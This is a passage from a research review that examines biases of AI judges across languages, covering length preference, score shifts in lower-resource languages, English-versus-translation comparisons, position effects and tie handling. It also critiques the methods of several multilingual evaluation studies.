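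The order-consistency figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Judges kept 65.6% of their Yoruba verdicts when the two answers were swapped, compared with 60.3% in English and 59.4% in Spanish. A judge choosing A or B at random would keep half. But this comparison includes only pairs with a readable verdict in both orders, so it excludes most attempts by the weakest judges.

A rough calculation shows how much guessing it would take to explain the whole drop. Suppose that judges which understood the text favoured the longer answer 66.7% of the time, as in English, and that all other verdicts were guesses. Guesses would then have to make up 78% of the total:

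0.22 × 66.7% + 0.78 × 50% ≈ 53.7%.

This much guessing is plausible for the small models but not for Gemini or GPT-5. The average counts every judge equally, so it probably reflects both a weaker preference for length among the strong judges and guessing by the weak ones.

Smaller differences in length can't explain the low figure either. The two answers in a Yoruba pair differed by 78 words on average, about 56% of the average answer's length, compared with 35% in English. If anything, this larger gap should have made a length bias easier to see.

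Soumik's English control, which compared complete answers with cut-off versions, would help separate the two explanations. A judge that understands Yoruba but ignores padding should still prefer the complete answer, while a judge that is guessing would choose it half the time.

### Padding answers in different scripts

In a small experiment from June 2026, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B chose between good answers in four languages and the same answers padded with repeated sentences.

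| Language | Wins for the padded answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |

The Hindi rate is more than three times the English rate, but the difference is only seven calls to the judge. Even with 80 independent calls, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15 if the true rates were equal. The calls were not independent, because the 40 in each language came from only ten source answers. With four calls per answer, one answer could account for all three English wins, and three answers for all ten Hindi wins.

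The sample suggests that this judge usually rejected repetition in all four languages, since the padded version won far less than half the time. It can't be used to rank the languages by length bias, and one small judge is weak evidence about others. The judge can also pick a padded answer through an ordinary mistake rather than because of its length. Across all the kinds of damaged answer in the experiment, the judge was right in 83.5% of Hindi comparisons and 66.0% of Swahili ones, yet padding won more often in Hindi.

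Padding tests are also technically harder to run across languages, because a program has to find the sentences before it can repeat them. A common rule for English splits text at a full stop followed by a space and a capital letter. This rule fails for Hindi, which has no capital letters and traditionally ends sentences with a vertical stroke (।), and for Arabic, which uses the full stop but has no capitals. Chinese has its own full stop (。), normally with no space after it, and Thai usually has no mark at the end of a sentence.

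Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words each, and a program pads it by repeating the first sentence. In English, the answer grows from 100 words to 120. If the program finds no sentence boundaries in the Hindi version, it treats the whole answer as one sentence and repeats it all, doubling the length. A program that skips single-sentence answers would leave the Hindi text unchanged, and the judge would compare two identical answers. Either result could look like a difference in length bias between languages.

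Edits that remove or change text have similar problems. Deleting every fifth word does nothing to a Chinese sentence if the program finds words by their spaces, and changing capitals to small letters has no effect in Hindi or Arabic. Researchers can catch most such failures by checking how much the edits change the length of answers in each language and having a speaker of the language read some of the edited answers.

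### Long and short translations of equal quality

Better-controlled evidence comes from machine translation, where AI judges score a translation against its source. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, had a model rephrase professional translations between English and ten other languages, in both directions. They used automatic scores to select pairs of versions similar in quality. Two professional bilingual annotators then compared each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs that both annotators called equal. This left 1,759 pairs of a shorter and a longer version, with 66 to 108 pairs for each language and direction.

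Since people saw no difference in quality, an unbiased judge should favour the longer version about half the time. In translations from English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured it 59.4% of the time on average across ten languages, ranging from 56.1% in Japanese to 64.7% in Korean. These differences are too small to show that the bias varies by language. With about 84 pairs per language and few ties, chance alone would give the ten figures a standard deviation of roughly five points, which is more than the 3.3 observed.

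The translations into English serve as a check because the judge was choosing only between English texts. The figures still ranged from 50.0% for translations from German to 65.4% for those from Arabic. That range is wider than the one across the ten target languages, so the differences in the Japanese and Korean figures are not evidence that those languages have an effect.

Llama 3.1-8B was close to neutral on average, but its results varied much more between languages. It favoured the longer version in 62.5% of Russian pairs and 34.7% of Portuguese ones. Chance alone could produce such a spread, because the model gave readable scores for both versions in only 731 pairs, or about 37 per language and direction.

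MetricX-24, a model that Google trained specifically to score translations, had the opposite bias in translations from English. It favoured the shorter version 56.4% of the time, with rates from 47.3% in German to 63.7% in Arabic. The direction of the bias depends on the judge, as it does in English. The differences between languages are again about as large as chance would produce.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these preferences follow the natural length of a language, measured as the number of tokens in a reference translation per token of the source. For six judges in both directions, they correlated this ratio across languages with the preference for shorter versions. Only one of the 12 correlations was statistically significant, and it was not significant when they used ranks instead. Chance could easily produce one such result in 12, so there is no good evidence that judges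 treat length differently in languages that need more tokens. However, samples of this size could miss a difference of ten points between two languages. All ten languages are also widely spoken, and lower-resource languages such as Yoruba could be different.

A second experiment found a length effect that may vary more by language. The researchers joined up to five consecutive passages of professionally translated text and scored the translation after each addition. They treated the text as free of errors, so the score should have stayed level. Instead, five passages scored lower than one in every language and for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by 1.8 to 8.6 points out of 100, depending on the language. Small flaws in the translations, which become more likely as text is added, may explain some of the drop.

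The researchers traced the drop for MetricX-24 partly to its training data, in which long, error-free translations were rare. Training it to predict errors per unit of length reduced the effect for longer passages. A judge can therefore mark down a translation for covering more material and still prefer the wordier of two translations of the same passage.

### How much of a language gap disappears at equal length

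*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) estimates how much answer length contributes to a gap between languages in a judge's results. It measures how much answer quality a model loses through safety training by having a pairwise judge compare the model's answers with those of a version without that training. The loss was greater outside English, by 19.3 points for Google's Gemma 3 and 10.9 for Qwen2.5. Among the 66% of pairs in which neither answer was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other, the gaps were smaller, at 13.3 and 8.0 points.

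About 30% of the gap disappeared when the answers had similar lengths. Not all of that is length bias, because the judge had instructions to reward specific and complete answers, and longer answers are often more complete. Length bias can't account for much of the remaining 70%, although some pairs in the matched set still differed in length by up to half.

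## The same answer scored separately in 23 languages

Pairwise tests can't detect a judge that scores everything in one language too high, so researchers need the judge to score the same answer in several languages, one version at a time. Zhou and colleagues did this in July 2026 and found that judges tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Earlier studies seem to disagree about whether scores in these languages are higher or lower, partly because they scored answers of different quality.

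### The experiment

The answers came from M-RewardBench and the English benchmark it translates, so each one existed in 23 languages. Zhou and colleagues scored only the rejected answer of each pair, because preferred answers cluster near the top of the scale, where differences between languages would be hard to see. Rejected answers aren't necessarily terrible, and the prompted judges gave these an average of more than 3 out of 5 in every language. The sample sizes work out to 100 answers in each of four categories: ordinary chat, chat questions designed to mislead judges, reasoning, and safety. Each judge therefore gave about 9,200 scores.

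Four of the judges were prompted language models: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1-70B and M-Prometheus 14B, the only one trained specifically for multilingual judging. Each had to return a whole number from 1 to 5 with no explanation, and the instructions did not define what each score meant. The researchers translated these instructions into the language of the answer, so the language of the instructions could also change a score. Mahmood and colleagues found that this language can matter even when the work being judged stays the same.

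The other four were reward models, which received only the question and the answer, so translated instructions can't explain their results. Each reward model has its own scale, so the researchers standardized the scores before averaging them. Each model's 92 published averages (23 languages in four categories) have a standard deviation of one. A difference of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation of those averages, but much less than half a standard deviation of the scores for individual answers.

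### Which languages scored high and low

The table gives average scores over the four categories for ten of the languages.

| Language | Aya | Qwen2.5 | M-Prometheus | Llama 3.1 | Four prompted judges | Four reward models (standardized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 3.77 | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 4.08 | 3.25 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Japanese | 4.00 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.64 | 3.46 | −0.14 |
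| Hebrew | 4.00 | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 4.05 | 3.33 | 2.57 | 3.60 | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Chinese | 4.07 | 3.14 | 2.67 | 3.46 | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| Indonesian | 4.06 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 3.46 | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.84 | 2.97 | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.90 | 3.07 | 2.63 | 3.33 | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 4.00 | 3.05 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Zhou and colleagues put the shift at about 0.4 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. For the prompted judges, the range from Italian to Hindi is 0.51 points, but Hindi is far ahead of the rest, and without it the range is 0.31. Hebrew ranks second on both kinds of chat question but ties with Polish for last on reasoning.

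The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight judges, but they explain little of why one answer scores higher than another. For 23 languages and n scores, the share of the variance that goes with language follows from the paper's test statistic, F:

share = 22F / (22F + n − 23).

This gives 0.6% for Aya and 6.5% for the reward model Skywork-Llama, the lowest and highest of the eight. Most of the variation comes from the answers themselves. A small shift can still matter if it moves every answer in a language the same way, because it doesn't average out over many answers.

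To test whether the shift follows the amount of available text, the researchers compared the scores with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between this share and the average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two orders were exact opposites. The ordinary correlation, which outliers affect more, was −0.58. The prompted judges showed a weaker association.

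The pattern nearly disappears for the prompted judges when the languages are grouped by M-RewardBench's resource classes instead. The six languages in the middle class average 3.40 and the 17 in the high class average 3.34. The gap is small because the high class includes Hindi and Persian. Neither class counts as lower-resource, so the results don't show what would happen in languages such as Yoruba or Amharic.

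Writing systems separate the high-scoring languages from the low-scoring ones almost as well as the amount of web text does. The 11 languages with the lowest scores from the prompted judges all use the Latin alphabet, and only two of the other 12, Vietnamese and Turkish, use it. The paper mentions a possible advantage for Latin-script languages, but their scores are lower on average, at least before adjusting for the amount of web text.

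Indonesian is the clearest exception to the trend. It belongs to the middle class, but on average the reward models score it as low as Chinese, and only English scores lower. Scores for Chinese vary widely between models. BTRM-Qwen, a reward model built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2, scores Chinese lowest of all 23 languages, while Skywork-Gemma, built on Google's Gemma 2, scores it fourth highest.

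Such disagreements are common. Zhou and colleagues compared the judges' average scores by language and found only a moderate correlation (0.59) even between two reward models built on the same Llama model. Some pairs of judges from different families had correlations near zero. They argue that judges still agree on which languages sit at the extremes, but M-Prometheus fits this poorly, with English fourth from the top and Arabic fourth from the bottom. Its scores also vary more between languages than those of the other three prompted judges, so its multilingual training did not remove the shift.

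### Two newer judges

Zhou and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which they call frontier judges, on two of the four categories. Qwen3 reasoned before scoring.

| Judge | Category | Highest minus lowest language | Rank correlation with web text | Highest three | Lowest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek | English, Korean, Japanese |
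| GPT-4.1-mini | Misleading chat | 0.55 | −0.71 | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew | English, French, Japanese |
| Qwen3-32B | Safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew | English, French, Italian |
| Qwen3-32B | Misleading chat | 0.71 | −0.73 | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek | French, English, Italian |

These ranges are for single judges, so they should be compared with the range for each older judge separately. Those varied from 0.46 to 0.97 points on safety and from 0.58 to 1.14 on misleading chat. Qwen3's range on safety is unusually wide, while GPT-4.1-mini is about as uneven as the older judges or slightly less so. Korean and Japanese tie for fourth place overall among the older prompted judges, but GPT-4.1-mini puts both near the bottom on safety.

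Both models date from April 2025, and neither was the largest of its family. By December 2026 they are well behind current judges such as GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 was highly consistent across languages in the exam test by Liu and colleagues, but that test did not measure shifts in scores, so it's unclear whether the newest models still show these shifts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026), a study of multilingual judging, recommends checking both the judge and the prompt in each language before using them.

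### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Suppose a judge scores the preferred and rejected answers to four questions, first in English and then in Hindi:

| Question | English, preferred | English, rejected | Hindi, preferred | Hindi, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

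The judge ranks three of the four pairs correctly in each language, so its pairwise accuracy is 75% in both. Every Hindi score is half a point higher, but adding the same amount b to both answers leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂.

The shift appears only when someone compares scores across languages. The rejected Hindi answer to question 3 gets 3.5, the same score as the preferred English answer to question 2. A fixed score cutoff would therefore accept more Hindi answers.

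One of the safety questions in the study asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred answer challenges the premise, and the rejected one accepts it. Skywork-Llama ranks the two correctly in English and Ukrainian, but it scores the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

Zhou and colleagues describe the judges' pairwise accuracy as above 90%, but in their own results, averaged over chat and safety, only BTRM-Qwen exceeds 90%. The other seven judges range from 80.0% to 88.5%. The calculation also counts ties as successes. With only five possible scores, the prompted judges probably tied often, and a judge that gave every answer a 4 would reach 100%. The argument doesn't depend on these figures, because a constant shift cancels out at any level of accuracy.

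The reward model URM-Llama ranks 97% of English chat pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew ones. A constant shift, such as adding half a point to every Hebrew score, could not cause that drop, so the model must also be worse at telling good Hebrew answers from bad ones.

### Earlier studies of single scores

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, cites several 2025 papers as finding lower scores in lower-resource languages. Other papers cite a 2023 study as finding the opposite. Neither description closely matches what the cited studies measured.

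*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with native speakers on about 7,400 texts in English and eight other languages. A writing application based on GPT-4 had produced the texts. Three native speakers and GPT-4 rated each one, with GPT-4 following English instructions. On the three scales that ran from 0 to 2, GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, including many where the native speakers gave less or disagreed. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the native speakers disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 gave full marks in almost all of those.

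The inflation was clearest in Chinese, Japanese and Czech. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Japanese annotators' agreement with one another was 0.91, and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.78. The English figures were 0.98 and 0.97. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled 10% of the words in each text. For one of the writing tasks, the shuffling never lowered GPT-4's rating of how natural a Chinese or Japanese text sounded. This may be partly because word order is fairly flexible in both languages, but GPT-4 may also have overlooked faults.

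This is evidence that GPT-4 was too generous compared with people. It doesn't show that the same answer scores higher in a lower-resource language, because the texts differed between languages and none of the languages was lower-resource. Native speakers also rated most of the texts as good, so there were few bad ones to test GPT-4 on.

A newer judge differed from human raters in the other direction. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's scores with those of native speakers on 100 samples of language-tutoring answers in ten African languages. GPT-5.2 gave lower scores on most criteria, especially teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and it disagreed with the speakers more in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic or Somali. GPT-5.2 may have underrated good answers, or the speakers may have been lenient. Without English scores for the same answers, the comparison can't show how GPT-5.2 treats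 these languages relative to English.

*Fairness or Fluency?* cites *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), among other papers, as evidence of lower scores. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, then translated them into Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They told the people who corrected the translations not to repair any mistakes in the answers. The judges received instructions, scoring criteria and a model answer, all in English.

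GPT-4o's scores matched the intended ones about equally well in every language. Its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.61 in Telugu to 0.66 in German. When judges missed the intended score, they were on average too generous. That is closer to what Hada and colleagues found than to the claim that lower-resource languages get lower scores.

Doddapaneni and colleagues also found that token counts can affect a judge directly. They trained their own judges from Llama 3.1-8B with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Llama's tokenizer splits Telugu and Bengali so finely that about 20% of the Telugu examples and 5% of the Bengali ones exceeded the limit. In those cases, a judge may have to score an answer without seeing all of the material.

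*Fairness or Fluency?* also cites Padarha and colleagues (2025) for lower scores but gives no figures. Another paper it cites is by Fu and Liu, whose judges graded only correct reference answers. Those answers deserve full marks, so misreading one can only lower its score. Zhou and colleagues instead scored rejected answers, which leave more room for errors that raise the score.

### Good answers lose points and bad ones gain them

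*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested good and bad answers in 122 languages, many of them lower-resource. The question asked for an example of a reading test in a given language. The good answer was a passage with a matching question and answer choices, translated by people. The bad answer combined a passage, question and choices from different tests that didn't match. The researchers used the same combinations in every language, with 50 examples per language.

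The good answers tended to score lower, and the bad ones higher, in languages with less available text. Prometheus 2, an open model trained for judging, gave one good answer a 5 in English but a 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described the question as "disconnected from the passage". It gave a bad answer a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, with praise for how well the passage supported the question. In both cases the model based its score on faults or strengths that did not exist.

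Son and colleagues summarize the effect with an index. They divide the average score gap between good and bad answers in each language by the largest such gap in any language, then average the results. Gaps of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages would give (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75, and equal gaps would give 1. OpenAI's models scored around 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models mostly stayed below 0.6. Like pairwise accuracy, this index doesn't detect when a judge raises or lowers every score in a language by the same amount.

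The studies differ in several ways besides the quality of the answers:

| Study | Answers scored | Judge's prompt | Languages | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hada and colleagues | Mostly good, different in each language | English | 9, none lower-resource | Scores higher than native speakers' |
| Doddapaneni and colleagues | Written to deserve 1 to 5 | English, with an English model answer | 6 | Errors generous on average |
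| Son and colleagues | One good, one incoherent | Explanations in English | 122 | Good answers lower, bad ones higher, with less text |
| Fu and Liu | Correct | English | 25 | Low agreement between languages |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rejected | In the answer's language | 23, none lower-resource | Higher with less web text |

The *MM-Eval* result could explain part of what Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose the invented example included a third language whose rejected answers get the same scores as Hindi's, but whose preferred answers get only 3.4, 3.2, 3.8 and 3.2. The judge still ranks three of the four pairs correctly. The rejected answers alone would show the same half-point rise as in Hindi, even though the preferred answers scored lower than in English. URM-Llama's low accuracy in Hebrew fits this kind of narrowing in the gap between preferred and rejected scores.

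Scores moving towards the middle of the scale can't explain all of the rise, though. On ordinary chat, the prompted judges gave the rejected English answers 3.72 on average and the Hindi versions 4.14. Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, so a judge that moved towards the middle when it understood less would have scored the Hindi answers lower. The judges may instead default to a fairly high score, such as 4, when they can't find a fault.

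Translation may also have improved some of the rejected answers. Doddapaneni and colleagues told their translators to keep every mistake. M-RewardBench used machine translation, as Son and colleagues point out, although Zhou and colleagues credit professional human translators. Either method could have smoothed over clumsy phrasing in the English answers. That could make English look harshly judged, but it wouldn't by itself explain why Hindi scores half a point more than Italian. The paper reports averages by language only for the rejected answers, so it's unclear whether scores for the preferred answers shift in the same way or the gap between the two narrows.

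## Two answers in different languages compared side by side

A judge's preference for one language cancels out when both answers are in the same language, but it can show up when the answers are in different languages. Two 2026 studies of such mixed pairs seem to disagree. One found that most judges favour English. The other found that judges nearly always rate an answer and its translation as equal, and lean towards Chinese when they don't.

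### A forced choice between English and another language

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. They dropped questions whose options were mostly formulas or numbers, leaving 11,478 per language. From each remaining question, they took the correct option and the wrong option that follows it in the list.

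The seven judges were GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3-70B, Aya Expanse 32B, and two models trained specifically for judging, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus. They had to answer "1" or "2", with no ties and no explanation. The prompt included an instruction not to consider the language of the answers.

When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The gaps between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, business and economics.

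In the mixed pairs, one option was in English and the other in one of the 14 languages. The researchers varied which option was correct and whether the question was in English or the other language. They then calculated

English preference = accuracy when the English option is correct − accuracy when the other option is correct.

Here is an invented judge:

| Question language | Accuracy, English option correct | Accuracy, other option correct | English preference |
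|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Other | 80% | 85% | −5 points |

In the top row, the judge chooses the English option in 90% of the pairs where it is correct and in 30% of those where it is wrong. Overall, it chooses English 60% of the time, whereas a judge without a preference would do so half the time. A preference of 20 points therefore means that the judge picks English 10 points too often.

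When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer for most of the languages it was paired with. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) describes a related pattern in which models that cite documents gave the correct citation a higher probability when the document was in English.

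Poor understanding of a language can push the measure in either direction, so a positive figure doesn't have to mean that a judge favors English. Suppose a judge can't read the Yoruba option and accepts the English one whenever it looks plausible, which happens for 90% of correct English options and 40% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% when the English option is correct and 60% when the Yoruba option is, which gives an English preference of 30 points. A stricter judge that also can't read Yoruba might accept only 70% of correct English options and 10% of wrong ones. Its accuracies would be 70% and 90%, and its English preference would be −20 points.

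### Whether the answer's language matters more than the question's

*Fairness or Fluency?* concludes that the language of the answers matters more than the language of the question for both kinds of pair. There are problems with this conclusion in each case.

For pairs in a single language, the paper writes accuracy with two labels, the language of the question followed by the language of the answers. It then defines

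question effect = Acc(English, English) − Acc(English, other),

answer effect = Acc(English, English) − Acc(other, English).

In the paper's notation, the top formula changes the language of the answers and keeps the question in English, so it measures the effect of the answers' language. The formula is labeled as the question effect, so the paper appears to have swapped the two names. Suppose accuracy is 85% when everything is in English, 75% with translated answers and 82% with a translated question. The printed formulas give a question effect of 10 points and an answer effect of 3, while the paper's description in words gives a question effect of 3 points and an answer effect of 10.

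The finding holds if the researchers calculated what they describe in words, but it should be reversed if they used the formulas as printed. An appendix lists the run with translated questions before the run with translated answers, in the same order as the two formulas, which suggests that only the labels inside the formulas are wrong. This is weak evidence, and we would need the accuracies for each run to be sure.

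The formulas for mixed pairs match the notation, but they measure different things. The answer effect is the average of the two English preferences, which is 7.5 points for the invented judge. The question effect is the difference in overall accuracy between English questions and the others, or 80% − 82.5% = −2.5 points. Neither figure reflects that translating the question moved this judge's preference by 25 points, from +20 to −5, so together they make the answers' language appear to matter more than the question's. A judge that always favoured answers in the language of the question could score zero on both.

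So these measures can't support the paper's claim that the preference for English depends more on the answer language than on the question language. The split between judges on translated questions suggests that the question language matters a good deal. For languages such as Portuguese and French, all the judges were also more accurate when the question was in the same language as the answers.

### GPT-5.1 and the order of the options

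The paper tested six of the judges on every mixed pair in both orders, but tested GPT-5.1 only in "the original option order", to save money. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single order can't separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Let the log-odds of choosing the English option be g + h when it comes first and g − h when it comes second, where g is the preference for that option and h is the preference for the first position. Averaging over both orders gives g, while a single order gives only g + h or g − h.

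How much this matters for GPT-5.1 depends on the order of the answers, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose the judge has no language preference and an accuracy of 80%, and being placed first raises an answer's chance of being chosen by five percentage points. If the English answer always came first, accuracy would be 85% when English is correct and 75% when it isn't, so the judge would appear to prefer English by 10 points. If the correct answer always came first, accuracy would be 85% in both cases and the measured preference would correctly be zero. GPT-5.1's result is therefore weaker evidence than the others, and it was the only proprietary model among the seven.

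### The same comparison in English, Chinese and a mixture

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, introduced a test called Judge-LS. It uses LLMBar, an English benchmark of 419 instructions, each with two full answers and a label for the one that follows the instruction better. LLMBar's creators designed 319 of the answer pairs to mislead judges. Yin used GPT-4.1 Mini, with instructions to preserve every error, to translate every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, such as a Chinese sentence that keeps English technical terms.

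Four judges compared the two answers in each version and in both orders. In two further comparisons per item, they compared the better English answer with its Chinese translation. Each judge therefore gave eight verdicts per item, for a total of 13,408 across all judges. Judges could declare a tie and were instructed in the prompt not to favour an answer because of its language or length.

The table covers the comparisons where both answers were in the same version. Accuracy gives half credit for a tie.

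| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Verdicts changed by Chinese | Verdicts changed by mixed text | English verdicts changed by swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
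| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

Changing the language altered 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts, about as many as swapping the order of two English answers did. Some of these changes may be noise, since Yin did not repeat identical calls. Yin used temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but estimates of the noise that remains at that setting vary a lot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that two identical calls disagreed in only 0.2% to 0.6% of pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict differed from its majority verdict in 7.9% of calls. That study used 29 deliberately close pairs, and its main experiment shuffled the answers between calls, so position effects may account for part of the figure.

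Noise alone wouldn't make every judge less accurate in Chinese, though. With ties counted as wrong, changing the language flipped 14.1% of GPT-4.1 Mini's comparisons between right and wrong and lowered its accuracy by 6.2 points. About 10% of its verdicts therefore went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. For DeepSeek, the figures are roughly 7% and 4%.

The loss could come from the judges' weaker comprehension of Chinese or from the translations. In many of LLMBar's pairs, the correct label depends on one small violation of the instruction, and a translation that removes the violation makes the original label wrong. Yin used a program to check the translations for empty fields, shortened text and missing numbers, but no bilingual reader checked their meaning. Without the 19 flagged items, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

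Mixed text also made judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Averaged over the four judges, swapping the order changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Gemini's rate rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text.

### An answer against its own translation

None of those figures shows a preference for one language, because the two answers were always in the same language. Each judge also made 838 comparisons between an answer and its translation, which test for that preference directly.

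| Judge | Tie | English wins | Chinese wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

Chinese answers win more often than English ones with every judge, but the lead is clear only for Claude (about 126 wins to 22) and GPT-4.1 Mini (31 to 6). The leads for DeepSeek (15 to 6) and Gemini (36 to 26) could be due to chance. When the judges declare a tie, they seem to be recognizing equal content, because they did so in less than 5% of the comparisons where one answer was better.

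The Chinese answers may also have won more because they were translated than because they were in Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all of them, so as a judge it may be favouring its own writing. That can't explain why Claude favoured Chinese by a larger margin, but Claude might like the tidier phrasing that machine translation often produces. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a method that could test this. A program translates a human-written text into another language and back, and the judge compares the result with the original in both orders. If Claude preferred English answers translated this way to the originals, its preference for Chinese would look more like a preference for machine-translated text.

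### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the conflict comes from whether the comparison allows ties. *BayesJudge* includes a proof that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge would have declared a tie. A judge that picks English in 60% of forced choices might have a definite preference in every pair. The same 60% would result if it saw no difference in 95% of pairs, preferred English in 3% and the other language in 2%, and split its forced guesses 60/40 in favor of English.

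*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Chen and Xiao tested whether AI judges discriminate between job applicants by having nine models compare résumés that differed only in hints about the applicant's cultural background. When the models had to choose, they appeared to select minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Yin's translations are similar because the two answers are supposed to be equal, so a tie is the right verdict.

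Judges may not declare ties even when they are allowed to. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three open models pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. All three declared a tie whenever the two texts were identical. When the wording differed, Llama 3.1-8B picked a winner every time, Qwen2.5-14B in 99% of calls and Qwen2.5-32B in 26%. A stricter prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate to zero, but also reduced its success at spotting small real differences from 94% to 50%. The high tie rates in Judge-LS therefore depend on the judges and the prompt as well as on the translations, and a judge with a weak preference for English could still declare ties.

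The other major difference is whether one answer is better. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing the English answer are 0.5 + d when it is correct and 0.5 − d when it is wrong, where d measures how well the judge knows the subject and 0.5 is a constant lean towards English. In a forced choice:

| Knowledge (d) | Accuracy, English correct | Accuracy, other correct | English preference |
|---|---|---|---|
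| 0 (pure guessing) | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| 3 (knows most answers) | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 points |

Both rows have the same lean, but it shows up much less in a judge that usually knows the answer. Differences in English preference between judges or languages in *Fairness or Fluency?* may therefore partly reflect how hard the judges found the questions. For the same reason, Yin's equal answers should have been a more sensitive test than exam questions if the judges had not been allowed to call ties.

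Answer length may also matter. An exam option is often a single phrase, such as "the action, apart from its effects, is morally permissible", so a judge that can't answer the question itself has little other information to use. With two full answers, a judge can compare them sentence by sentence and detect that one is a translation of the other. No experiment has compared short options with full answers while keeping everything else the same.

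Finally, the studies have no judge in common. Yin tested only Chinese, which has plenty of training text, so the result can't be extended to Yoruba or Swahili. Yin also doesn't say whether the instruction was in English or Chinese when the judge compared an answer with its own translation. If it was in Chinese, a preference for Chinese would fit the behaviour of judges such as M-Prometheus, and the studies would conflict less.

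A judge's preference in a direct comparison can also differ from its separate scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that the same answer received higher scores in languages with less web text, but a judge that scores the Hindi answer higher separately may still choose the English one when it sees both.

### What the results say about length

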